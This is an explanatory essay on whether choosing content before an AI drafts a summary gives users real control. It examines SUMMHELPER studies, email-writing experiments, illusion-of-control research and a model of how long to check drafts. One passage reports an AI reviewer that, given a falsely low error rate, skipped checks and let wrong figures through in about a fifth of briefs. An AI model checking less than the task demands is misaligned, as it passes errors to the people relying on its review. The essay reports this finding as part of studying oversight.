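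According to Slobodkin and colleagues, participants particularly liked having two steps because this gave them "greater confidence and control in producing the final output". The study doesn't show what the control was greater than, because nobody in it had post-edited an automatic summary. Participants could only compare SUMMHELPER with what they remembered or imagined. The quoted words are also the researchers' paraphrase of what several participants told them.

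The questionnaire doesn't show whether users were confident that the summary was right. The statement "I felt very confident using the system" scored 4.5 out of 5, but someone can be confident about operating a tool without being confident in the summary.

Slobodkin and colleagues justify their number of participants with a principle from usability testing that six evaluators are enough for a prototype. The principle is reasonable for finding faults in an interface, and participants did find some, such as a confusing icon for switching between highlighting and erasing. But measuring a difference between two workflows usually takes many more people.

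### SUMMHELPER against post-editing

For the comparison, the researchers recruited six more acquaintances, aged 24 to 35, and used the same two articles and the same story about an internship. Each person summarised one article with SUMMHELPER and the other with ONLYSUMM, a cut-down version of it. ONLYSUMM summarised the whole article automatically and showed the result next to the source for editing. The order of the systems varied, as did the article used with each.

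Participants then compared the systems on 32 statements. A rating of 1 meant that the statement fitted ONLYSUMM better, and 5 meant that it fitted SUMMHELPER better, so 3 is the neutral point. Thirty statements came from a standard questionnaire on usefulness, ease of use, ease of learning and satisfaction. The researchers added two on the process of summarising:

- "I found it easy to control what information to include in the final summary"
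- a similar statement about how easy it was to "make sure the final summary had all the information I wanted"

| Group of statements | Number of statements | Average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation process | 2 | 4.7 (0.5) |
| Usefulness | 8 | 4.3 (0.5) |
| Satisfaction | 7 | 4.1 (0.6) |
| Ease of use | 11 | 3.6 (0.6) |
| Ease of learning | 4 | 3.1 (0.3) |

The two added statements drew the strongest preference. Six people rated both, and their 12 ratings could average 4.7 only if at least eight were 5. The small standard deviation makes it very unlikely that anyone leaned towards ONLYSUMM on either statement. However, the scale only compares the two systems, so a participant who felt well in control with both, and slightly more so with SUMMHELPER, could give the same rating as one who felt helpless with ONLYSUMM.

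Scores for single statements would have been useful, but Slobodkin and colleagues report only group averages. The eight statements on usefulness include both "It gives me more control over output" and "It saves me time when I use it". Participants took about 60% longer with SUMMHELPER than with ONLYSUMM (11.1 minutes on average versus 7.0), so the usefulness average of 4.3 could include a low rating for time.

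The researchers also watched people work. With ONLYSUMM, four of the six participants skimmed the article and quickly accepted the automatic summary with minimal changes. With SUMMHELPER, all six carefully weighed each suggested highlight, often kept only part of it, and considered passages the system had not suggested.

### Other differences between the two systems

Slobodkin and colleagues' poster lists two features that ONLYSUMM lacked, human content selection and "mapping assistance" (the source links). A participant who preferred SUMMHELPER may have preferred it for either reason. The links mattered to at least one person, who started with SUMMHELPER and was frustrated to find no links in ONLYSUMM.

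This affects the two control statements differently. Controlling what to include is mainly about selection. Making sure that the summary has everything is partly about checking, which links make easier whether or not the user has highlighted anything. Slobodkin and colleagues report one average for the two statements, so we can't separate the ratings.

Links may affect how much control people feel over a system even when the way it works hasn't changed. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 creative professionals to develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from research documents. Both versions of the assistant had numbered citations that opened the documents. One version also underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how well it matched its source, and a click took the user to the exact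 passage. This version also had a map of the documents, but only six people clicked on anything in it.

The assistant retrieved and generated text in the same way in both versions. Participants found the version with the underlines easier to steer (4.77 out of 7, against 4.08, p = 0.025) and easier to intervene in (4.50 against 3.65, p = 0.004). They also rated their control higher (4.50 against 3.88), but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.069). If better links can raise ratings this much when both versions already have citations, they could account for a fair part of SUMMHELPER's 4.7.

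The systems also used different models. ONLYSUMM's drafts came from BART, an older model trained to write generic summaries of news articles, while SUMMHELPER's came from a Flan-T5 model trained to follow highlights. Nobody rated the drafts, so it is unclear how good BART's were. If they were worse than SUMMHELPER's, participants may simply have preferred the better drafts, but if they were good, accepting them quickly may have been sensible.

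BART also had a limitation that matters more today, which is that users couldn't give it instructions. An officer who uses a chatbot for post-editing would normally write a prompt, and could ask for a summary for councillors that covers any bridge the inspectors want closed. The prompt gives the officer some influence before the draft exists, without highlighting. A modern version of ONLYSUMM would therefore probably do better on the control statements.

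The participants knew the researchers, who sat with them and explained both systems. They may have wanted to be kind about a friend's work, and they could easily have guessed that the friend had built the version with more features. However, they were practically neutral on ease of learning, which suggests that they were not automatically favoring SUMMHELPER.

The instructions could have influenced them in the same direction. According to the instructions, "meticulous attention to detail is mandatory" and the summary had to reflect the interns' own effort and understanding. Someone who takes this seriously may feel better about a tool that makes them work. But the instructions were the same for both systems, and four people still skimmed with ONLYSUMM.

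Six participants also can't be divided evenly among the four combinations of two possible orders and two ways of pairing articles with systems. Practice or an easier article might therefore have helped one system slightly more.

### What six people can show

All six participants favoured SUMMHELPER overall. A sign test asks how surprising that would be if people had no real preference and each participant was equally likely to choose either system. The probability that all six would agree is

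2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031.

The 2 accounts for the possibility that all six participants preferred ONLYSUMM instead. The result is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with six participants, only a unanimous preference could produce a p-value that low. If one participant had preferred ONLYSUMM, the p-value would have been 0.22.

The change in reading behaviour has weaker statistical support. Two people were meticulous with both systems, so they don't favour either side, and the test leaves them out. The other four all skimmed with ONLYSUMM and were meticulous with SUMMHELPER. The probability that four people would change in the same direction by chance is

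2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125,

or one in eight. Two more people with the same pattern would have brought it down to 0.031.

The small sample also makes it very uncertain how common these reactions are. The 95% confidence interval is 54% to 100% for the share of people who would prefer SUMMHELPER, and 22% to 96% for the share who would skim with ONLYSUMM. The data are therefore consistent with most people accepting automatic summaries after a quick look, but also with only about a quarter doing so.

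These calculations account only for chance. They assume that the participants resemble the people who will use such tools, which is doubtful for volunteers from the researchers' own circle. A p-value also cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of source links, and a study of 600 people using the same two systems would have the same problem. Slobodkin and colleagues do call their studies "small-scale" in the abstract.

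### Control, confidence and errors

The comparison supports a limited conclusion that people like these participants feel more in control with SUMMHELPER than with a generic summary they can only edit. The questions were about felt control, participants strongly preferred SUMMHELPER, and nobody seems to have disagreed. But we don't know how much of the feeling comes from choosing the content, because the links and the model changed at the same time.

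The evidence on confidence is weaker. None of the 32 statements is about whether the finished summary is correct or fit to use. The closest is about whether it contains all the information the user wanted. Slobodkin and colleagues report that participants' comments "consistently indicated higher confidence and satisfaction with their completed work" after using SUMMHELPER, but they give no count of these comments. People who have spent four more minutes on a summary might well feel surer of it even if it is no better.

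The study did not measure error correction. Slobodkin and colleagues did not count the errors in the drafts or the finished summaries, or grade the final texts, so the study gives no catch rate for either system. They conclude that SUMMHELPER led to a more thorough process, which fits what they saw, but an officer can read a report thoroughly and still sign a summary with the wrong year in it.

For the same reason, the study can't show that the four people who skimmed did any harm. The summaries they accepted may have been good. Lai and colleagues did have the final texts rated in their larger experiment on post-editing, but they compared post-editing with writing by hand, so those ratings don't show whether skimming did harm.

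### How the same people read differently

The most useful finding may be that the four people who skimmed the articles with ONLYSUMM worked meticulously with SUMMHELPER within about the same half hour, so they were not careless by nature. They had the same instructions each time, and the articles took only three or four minutes to read, so skimming saved little time.

Part of the difference is built into the workflow, because users have to read at least some of an article to highlight it sensibly. But SUMMHELPER users could have avoided most of that effort by asking for suggestions, ticking them all and continuing, much as some people in ONLYSUMM simply accepted the summary. No participant did this, and they trimmed the suggestions instead.

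Participants might not do so without a researcher in the room. The researchers who judged the behaviour had built the system and knew which version each person was using, and they don't explain how they told skimming from careful reading. A log of scrolling and time per passage would have been more convincing. The average times are consistent with the researchers' impressions, but they aren't broken down into reading, waiting for the model and editing.

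Qin and colleagues provide some independent support, since their participants also read for longer when an AI drew on their highlights. However, those participants did not rate the reading as more demanding than the other group did, so longer reading with SUMMHELPER may not mean closer reading either.

Participants in the usability study thought the two steps helped them understand the articles, but nobody tested their comprehension. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) makes the idea plausible. In its experiment, students took lecture notes with three levels of AI help and then took a test. Those with intermediate help scored 3.17 points higher than those with fully automated notes (p = 0.0003) and 2 points higher than those with minimal help (p = 0.031). The minimal-help group did no better than the fully automated group. More work for the person was therefore not always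 better, and a tool that made the officer highlight everything unaided could leave them too much to do.

### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published another direct comparison of select-then-review and post-editing for summaries, with either current or older models. The closest experiments are on email, where users also choose some of the content before the model writes a full draft, but the drafts are replies rather than summaries.

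The larger one is by Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*. They had 126 people answer nine emails each on their own phones, three with each of three methods:

- **Sentences first.** Participants tapped sentences in the incoming email and answered each one, either in their own words or by accepting a suggestion. They could then have the AI turn the answers into a full reply, check its changes and edit the text.
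- **Whole reply.** Participants could enter a prompt, and the AI wrote the full reply for them to accept and edit.
- **No AI.** Participants typed the reply themselves.

Participants received a briefing on what their replies had to convey, for example that they couldn't attend a school reunion on a certain date. The briefing was not part of the input to the model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers could therefore check whether each reply contained what its sender was supposed to convey, which comes much closer to measuring actual control than anything in the SUMMHELPER studies.

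| | Sentences first | Whole reply | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per email | 2.95 minutes | 2.03 minutes | 3.20 minutes |
| Replies that missed a key point of the briefing | 23% | 18% | 13% |
| Participants who liked this method best | 55 | 62 | 5 |

After each email, participants rated the statement "I was in control of the content of my reply". Both AI methods scored lower than typing by hand and did not differ significantly from each other. Compared with asking for a whole reply, choosing sentences first took almost a minute longer and produced slightly more replies that missed a key point (p = 0.040).

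This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that having users act before the model is enough to keep them in control. But the experiment did not force people to act first. They could skip selecting sentences and let the AI write everything, and they more or less did so for 136 of 378 emails. They skipped less often when the incoming email was longer. Most of the emails were very short, with a median of 57 words, so people had little to select from. Selection might matter more with a long report.

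What participants typed mattered more than the method they used. When the AI wrote a full reply without their input, 49% of the replies missed a key point. With the whole-reply method, participants entered a prompt straight away for 82% of emails, so they were guiding the model too, which ONLYSUMM's users couldn't do. This could explain why the two AI methods felt equally controllable here, while SUMMHELPER clearly beat ONLYSUMM.

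The question format may also have affected the results. Zindulka and colleagues' participants rated each method separately, whereas Slobodkin and colleagues' participants compared two systems on a single scale with one system at each end. When Zindulka and colleagues asked people to explain which method they liked best, 29% of comments from those who preferred the sentences-first method mentioned control, compared with 8% from those who preferred whole replies. People seem to notice the difference in control when they compare the methods directly, even if it barely shows in separate ratings.

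Participants also handled suggestions less carefully than SUMMHELPER's participants did. They accepted a suggestion for 83% of the sentences they replied to, and left 92% of accepted suggestions unedited. They didn't make up for this by editing more at the end. When they had accepted an AI-improved version of their answers, they sent it unchanged 84% of the time. When the AI drafted the whole reply, they sent 78% of the drafts unedited.

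The participants in the study by Zindulka and colleagues were paid strangers who worked alone and had nothing to lose from a poor reply. The researchers suspect that some of them accepted suggestions to finish sooner. The SUMMHELPER participants were acquaintances who were observed and had been told to be meticulous. An officer with forty summaries to clear is probably somewhere between these two groups.

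*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer loss of control. Twelve people in Japan each answered formal emails using three methods, with six emails per method. In the first, GPT-4o turned the incoming email into questions with possible answers, such as whether the user would agree to join a committee, and drafted a reply from the participant's choices. In the second, participants wrote the prompt themselves. In the third, they replied without AI.

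Compared with writing prompts, answering questions reduced participants' workload (p = 0.018), made it easier to see what the sender wanted (p = 0.005), and left them more satisfied (p = 0.029). But they felt less in control of the content (p = 0.006) and less like the writers of the reply (p < 0.001). Since satisfaction rose while felt control fell, there is good reason not to treat SUMMHELPER's satisfaction score of 4.1 as further evidence of control.

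StepWrite also drafts from answers to questions, and its users rated their sense of agency highest with that tool. This may be because they answered aloud in their own words, while Miura and colleagues' participants could mostly pick from options the system had written. If so, suggested highlights might give users less sense of control than highlights they find themselves. This is only a reasonable guess, because one experiment had 12 participants and the other had 25.

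Qin and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1 also raises the question of whether people who select first then check less. Participants whose highlights fed the AI made an average of 588 edits while writing their essays, compared with 1,847 in the group whose suggestions drew on the full articles. This gap probably arose mostly because the second group wrote more text of their own, since the two groups revised a similar share of the AI's words (the difference was not significant, p = 0.21).

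## Feeling in control and being in control

When the officer signs the summary, nobody can tell them how many errors are left in it, so they can only go by how confident and in control they feel. Those feelings can be misleading. The physicians trusted the AI drafts but failed to correct most of the errors in them. However, they had not chosen what the drafts covered, and people who choose the content might judge their control better.

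### What people say about highlighting

Cheng and colleagues studied what people want from each of their five kinds of interaction by interviewing 16 freelancers with some experience of editing or summarising. Before the interview, each participant summarised two Reddit posts, two news articles and two US government bills. During the interview, they tried a mock-up of each kind of interaction. The mock-ups didn't use AI. The researchers had prepared the texts themselves, and in the mock-up for writing with assistance, one of them played the AI by typing suggestions.

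In the mock-up for guiding, participants set the length and style of the summary with sliders and highlighted passages to include. Most of them appreciated this control, and one liked "being able to choose the parts that you think are important". But they couldn't edit the result. Another participant said that the mock-up "doesn't have as much control as it seems", because at the final stage "you're stuck with it". Most participants wanted at least to proofread the text, or to "have the final say" on whether it was good enough.

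People who have the final say may still be reluctant to use it. One participant described an AI summary as an "authority" and expected most people to go along with it. The participant who liked choosing the important parts also hesitated to edit an AI summary heavily, asking "should I question what the AI thinks is important?" Highlighting might make that question easier to answer, because if the system omits a passage the user marked, the user can correct the draft for not following an instruction, without having to question the AI's choice of what is important.

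How much control participants wanted depended on the text. One was willing to "relinquish a little bit of control" for speed, while another wanted more control over summaries of government bills because they were more serious. A third wouldn't use AI for a long text on an unfamiliar subject, the kind the officer has to summarise, because they couldn't tell whether it had written what they wanted.

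These interviews are good evidence of what people want but weak evidence of what highlighting does for them. The summaries were prepared in advance, so they could not adapt freely to what a participant highlighted. Participants who praised the control had therefore not seen a draft that a model wrote from their choices, and may have been judging the idea or enjoying the act of choosing.

### Guiding, selecting and editing headlines

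Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs*, tested a working system on a smaller task. They hired 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing to produce headlines for 20 news articles each. The participants worked in four groups of ten:

- One group wrote the headlines unaided.
- One group picked from three headlines that GPT-3.5 had generated.
- One group chose from keywords that the model suggested, and then picked from three headlines that emphasised them.
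- One group chose keywords, picked a headline and could then edit it.

Twenty evaluators ranked the results, along with the articles' original headlines and headlines that GPT-3.5 had produced without human help.

| Method | Felt control (1 to 5) | Difficulty (0 to 100) | Minutes spent on 20 headlines | Average rank (1 is best, 6 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing unaided | 3.8 | 30.9 | 37 | 3.8 |
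| Picking | 3.4 | 25.0 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Keywords and picking | 3.9 | 19.7 | 14 | 3.4 |
| Keywords, picking and editing | 3.9 | 20.3 | 33 | 3.4 |

The differences in felt control and difficulty were not significant. Choosing keywords as well took only about three minutes longer than just picking a headline, and it led to significantly better headlines. Adding an editing step more than doubled the time without improving the ranking or the feeling of control. The original headlines ranked no better than those GPT-3.5 produced alone, with both averaging 3.2.

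Nine of the ten people who could edit changed at least one headline, and on average they changed 8.5 of the 20. Most changes were small. One editor replaced "ruining the environment" with "contributing to climate change" in a headline about lawns. Such a change can make a headline more accurate without improving its rank for overall quality. Ding and colleagues did not count factual errors, so we can't tell whether the extra time made the headlines more accurate.

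They also doubt their own measure of control. Participants rated the statement "I could influence the final headlines for the news articles", which was true to some extent in every group. Each participant also used only one method and had nothing to compare it with. With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point, so it does not show that people felt equally in control with every method. The control ratings would also have been a poor guide to the other results in the table. People who wrote unaided chose every word, but they rated their control about the same as the other groups did, and their headlines ranked lowest.

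The model proposed the keywords, so they resemble suggested highlights more than highlights that users find themselves. Several participants found the suggestions vague or irrelevant, and some wanted to go back and try other keywords after seeing the headlines. The officer may want to do the same with highlights, since it is hard to know what a selection leaves out before reading the draft. A headline is also quick to check, so skipping the editing step is much less risky than it would be with two pages of figures about bridges.

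### Choices that change little or nothing

A more serious objection to relying on felt control is that people can feel in control when their choice has no effect. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer described an experiment in which office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their ticket and others received one, but every ticket had the same chance of winning. When someone later offered to buy the tickets, people who had chosen theirs wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

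Unlike choosing a lottery ticket, highlighting affects the outcome, as the tests of models that write from highlights showed. Langer's result is more relevant to what highlighting does not affect. The officer's choice of the passage about the closure has no bearing on whether the model copies a year correctly from another passage. If choosing the content makes the officer surer of the whole summary, part of that confidence has no basis. This extrapolates from the price of lottery tickets to proofreading, so it is a reason to check and not a finding about summaries.

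Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, studied controls whose effects are hard to verify. Participants browsed a social media feed with a slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity, but for some participants it only shuffled them. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not behave as they expected, they often held themselves responsible.

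A later experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no control. In the 2018 experiment, the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point out of seven. In this one, the largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to only 0.13 points. One reason is that about 70% of the people who had a slider never used it, and having one on the screen did not by itself make them feel more in control.

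Among people who did use the fake slider, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. The estimate for the working slider was slightly lower, and both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. So the illusion was small, but there was no sign in the ratings that people felt more in control with a slider that worked. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use such ratings to judge a writing tool.

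Unlike these participants, who had no simple way to test the slider, the officer can compare SUMMHELPER's draft with their highlights. But an officer who relies on a general impression could easily be fooled, because any decent summary of the report will mention many of the things they marked. If the closure is missing, the officer may blame themselves, assuming they forgot to highlight it when the model left it out. Checking the highlights on page 71 would settle the question.

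People can also fail to notice that they did not get what they chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

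A similar swap happened in the flood-wall draft, when the model changed the user's chosen figure of 300 homes to 120. An officer who has marked 60 passages has much more to remember than someone who has just looked at two faces, and might miss the swap and then defend the wrong number when a councillor asks about it. However, the participants who judged faces had no reason to suspect a trick, nothing depended on their answers, and they could not look up what they had chosen. The officer can look up the highlights, and the second pass of a review consists of doing so. The experiment is therefore a good argument for comparing the draft with the highlights rather than with one's memory of them.

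The result most relevant to post-editing comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). Participants forecast students' test scores and could either rely on an imperfect statistical model or make the forecasts themselves. Far more people chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustments made little difference. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think that the model was better than they were.

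Those participants gained from using the model because its forecasts were generally better than their own. An officer gains from accepting a draft only if the draft is good. Being able to edit an AI summary may make people more willing to accept it, even if they change only two adjectives, and highlighting a few passages may have the same effect. The experiment tested people's willingness to use an algorithm, not their ability to find its mistakes. Still, post-editing also gives users a feeling of control, so the risk that this feeling is false is not by itself a reason to prefer either workflow.

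### Effective prompts and popular prompts

Reviewers can also misjudge what helps them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw the source material, the AI's plan and the draft based on it. The researchers had planted a fault in three of the five plans (an inappropriate step in one, a missing essential step in another and irrelevant steps in the third), and each fault carried over into the draft.

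Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered a prompt that depended on their group, and rated them again. They then wrote feedback on any problems they had noticed, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. The groups differed as follows:

- **Assumptions** (45 people). Participants picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed in order to include it.
- **What if** (50 people). Participants picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
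- **Both** (59 people). Participants answered the assumptions prompt and then the "what if" prompt.
- **No prompt** (60 people). Participants clicked a button to continue.

The researchers measured *overreliance* as the share of responses to the three faulty tasks in which participants accepted the faulty work. Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the "what if" prompt, a significant difference (p = 0.008). The reported effect size (Cramér's V = 0.19) implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, unless overreliance was very rare or very common overall.

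However, neither prompt differed significantly from having no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively, but the results show only that it worked better than the "what if" prompt. The assumptions prompt may have reduced overreliance, the "what if" prompt may have increased it, or both.

A further analysis measured the accuracy of people's feedback on all five tasks, including the two without planted faults, and adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. The adjustment reversed the ranking of the groups. Before it, the assumptions group was the most accurate, followed by both prompts, no prompt and "what if". After it, the reported accuracy was 33% for assumptions, 42% for both prompts, 52% for no prompt and 58% for "what if". The adjustment also reversed the result for the tasks, so that faulty work appeared easier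 to judge than faultless work.

The most likely explanation is that the adjusted figures are shares of wrong answers. If so, they support the assumptions prompt, with about 67% correct answers compared with 48% for no prompt. Even then, the evidence that it beats no prompt is mixed, since one test gave p = 0.002 and another, which corrected for multiple comparisons, gave p = 0.33. If the figures are labeled correctly, they contradict the main finding. An office should therefore test the prompt on its own documents before relying on it.

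According to the abstract, users perceived the "what if" prompt as more helpful, but the detailed ratings show no significant difference between it and the assumptions prompt. Participants rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than either alone. Yet the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group, and participants found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt. The mismatch between ratings and results is therefore clearer for the combined prompts than for the "what if" prompt.

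In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found a sharper mismatch in an earlier experiment on decisions made with AI help. They tested *cognitive forcing*, interface designs that make people think before they can accept a machine's advice. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the advice, but the ones that reduced it most got the least favourable ratings. They also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others.

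These results make it risky to choose between workflows by asking users which one they prefer. They also suggest that it would help the officer to ask, during selection or review, what must be true for a sentence to hold. For example, if a sentence says that work on the flood wall will begin in May, asking what must happen before then leads the officer back to the permit, which the highlight cut off. Asking what would happen if work began later could produce a thoughtful answer about costs without anyone rereading the source.

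### Suggestions that require the writer to act

If people tend to accept whatever appears on the screen, a designer can require them to contribute before they can finish. In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) propose tools that need the writer's involvement throughout. They accept that such tools are slower, in the hope that writers will gain control and think harder about their choices.

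In one of Arnold and Kim's prototypes, a writer asks a chatbot to revise a text but then has to type the chatbot's answer. Buttons offer likely next words, as on a phone keyboard, and the writer can tap one or type something else. Arnold and Kim imagine a Wikipedia editor who asks for a more engaging introduction to an article about a book. The buttons offer "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". The editor notices that all three adjectives are empty and stops to read the rest of the article and work out what is interesting about the book.

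The other prototype marks words in the writer's own text where a change might serve a stated goal. Pointing at a marked word shows a single alternative, which may hint at a different direction for the sentence. Writers have to make any changes themselves. For a summary, marks like these could show the officer where to look without adding another sentence to check.

To compare tools, Arnold and Kim define an *amplification ratio*:

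amplification ratio = information in the system's output / information in the user's input

Information here means *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable something is, usually given in bits. A request for a complete essay has a high ratio of output to input information because a short prompt produces a long text. Accepting a correction with one click also has a high ratio.

Applying the idea to the officer shows how different the two workflows are. There are so many ways to choose 60 sentences from a 2,400-sentence report that a selection can carry up to

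log₂ C(2400, 60) ≈ 400 bits,

where C(2400, 60) is the number of possible selections. A decision to accept or reject a finished draft carries at most one bit. Post-editing can add much more if the officer rewrites the text, but an officer who skims and approves it contributes almost nothing. Suggested highlights fall somewhere in between. If the officer accepts all of them, the selection is the system's work and the officer's contribution is again tiny.

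But a large contribution is not necessarily a good one. Someone who highlighted 60 sentences at random would reach the full 400 bits, because random choices are the hardest to predict. A sensible officer would contribute less by this measure, because some of their choices, such as marking the closure, are easy to predict. The ratio therefore describes influence over the text, not actual control.

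Arnold and Kim have tested the prototypes only informally, mostly on themselves. They found both useful for small edits but not for larger revisions, because the tools draw attention to individual words. They also point out that a writer can tap through the suggestions without thinking, and that even writers who do think may feel less ownership of the result. Requiring involvement can also make people feel less in control, as it did for Qin and colleagues' participants, who highlighted almost half of the articles.

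### How much of the feeling is earned

People who feel in control after highlighting may still have some basis for the feeling. Unlike a fake slider, highlighting requires users to read the source and make decisions about it, and this can change how they work. Most of the people who preferred SUMMHELPER also worked more carefully with it, so they may have felt more in control partly because they had done more of the work that control requires.

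Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 other people offer some support for this. Participants often went back to the source material while answering the prompts, even if they had paid little attention to it before. One had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led this person back to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source. The prompt helped them turn a vague doubt into something specific to check, much as a highlight helps a reviewer know what to look for in a draft.

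These participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more careful. Users' feeling of control can also improve more than their behaviour does. For instance, Joshi and Vogel's participants felt much more ownership when they chose passages themselves, but their comprehension did not measurably improve.

How justified people are in feeling in control probably depends on what they feel in control of. Officers who have gone through the report and marked the closure have good reason to feel that they decided what the summary should cover. They have less reason to feel in control of the facts, because the model can change a figure even when they highlight carefully.

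This suggests asking users narrower questions than whether they felt in control. An officer could truthfully agree with "I decided which topics the summary covers" but not with "I checked the figures against the report". A record of the highlights can test the first claim, and a log of which source passages the officer opened during the review can help test the second. The log can't show that the officer noticed the wrong year, but an officer who never returned to the page with the right year has little reason to feel sure that the year in the draft is correct.

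## Choosing a workflow and testing it

Selecting first takes more of the officer's time than post-editing. Whether the extra time is well spent depends on how many errors selecting first prevents and how much trouble an error causes once the councillors have the summary. Nobody has measured how many errors it prevents, but a simple model of checking shows which numbers matter.

### How long to check a draft

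Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, using a formula from a 1946 US Navy report on how to look for things. If a draft contains an error, the chance that a reviewer finds it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the mean time it takes to find an error. Suppose κ is 5 minutes. Two minutes of checking then find 33% of errors, and ten minutes find 86%. Each extra minute finds about 18% of whatever errors remain, so the early minutes achieve the most.

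If source links halve κ to 2.5 minutes, a reviewer finds 55% of the errors in the same two minutes. The halving is an assumption, roughly in line with the shorter checking times that *Attribute First, then Generate* reports for summaries. According to Lijo, the prediction that easier checking lets fewer errors through is untested.

A single κ also hides large differences between errors. If the missing bridge takes 30 minutes to find on average, someone who checks for two minutes has only a 6% chance of finding it.

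To work out how long a reviewer should check, Lijo adds three quantities: the share of drafts that contain an error (*q*), the minutes it takes to repair one (*R*), and the minutes of trouble it causes if it gets through (*c*). Checking is worth the time only if *q* is above

*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error is counted as 600 minutes lost, so the threshold *q*† is about 0.85%. When *q*, the chance that a draft contains an error, is above that threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each, and about 0.85% of the finished texts will still contain one.

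That last figure doesn't depend on how good the model is. If a better model makes errors in only 2% of drafts, a reviewer who follows the formula checks for about four minutes and still lets errors through in 0.85% of texts. The reviewer saves eight minutes, but the texts are no more accurate. Halving κ does make them more accurate. With errors in 10% of drafts, it cuts checking time to about eight minutes and the share of texts with an error to 0.42%. An office that can afford either a newer model or better source links might therefore do better to buy the links.

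The formula assumes that a draft contains at most one important error, that reviewers never raise false alarms, and that every repair works. People also don't calculate how long to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a related model that covers both the decision to use AI and the effort of checking. In that model, lowering the effort of a repair to 80% of the effort of redoing the whole task hardly changed the quality of the work. But that is a modest reduction, and correcting a wrong year takes far less than 80% of the effort of writing a summary.

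### Believing the model is better than it is

Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 1% do. By Lijo's formula, the reviewer checks for less than a minute and saves about 12 minutes per draft, partly by not repairing the errors that go unnoticed. Errors get through in 8.5% of texts, ten times as many as before. Each one takes up 600 minutes, so the additional errors take up about 46 minutes per draft, and the office loses about 33 minutes overall.

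A manager who looks only at working time will see a faster reviewer but not the harm from missed errors, which appears later and often falls on someone else. Overestimating the error rate does much less harm. A reviewer who believes the model is ten times worse than it is loses only about seven minutes per draft, so it makes sense to err on the side of suspicion. The exact figures depend on the formula, but for any pattern of finding errors over time, someone who underestimates the error rate has less reason to check, so they finish sooner or at the same time and let through at least as many errors.

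Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 short briefs, each with nine figures about three companies, and could look up one line of the companies' accounts at a time. When its prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3% instead, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer lines per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

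Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it made the correction, so it missed errors only because it didn't look. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. It also tended to check either everything or nothing, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change. This pattern may not reflect human behaviour, because the prompt stated the cost of a lookup and of an error, and the reviewer could compare them directly.

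The human evidence is less direct. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. This comparison between correct and wrong suggestions doesn't show how much of the drop came from the first ten suggestions.

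### What selection has to achieve to pay for itself

SUMMHELPER's users took 4.1 minutes longer per summary than they did when post-editing. Lijo's *break-even defect cost* turns such a difference into a price:

break-even cost = extra minutes per summary / errors prevented per summary.

The number of errors prevented has to be an assumption:

| Errors prevented per 100 summaries (assumed) | Selection pays if an error costs more than |
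|---|---|
| 20 | 20.5 minutes |
| 10 | 41 minutes |
| 2 | 205 minutes |

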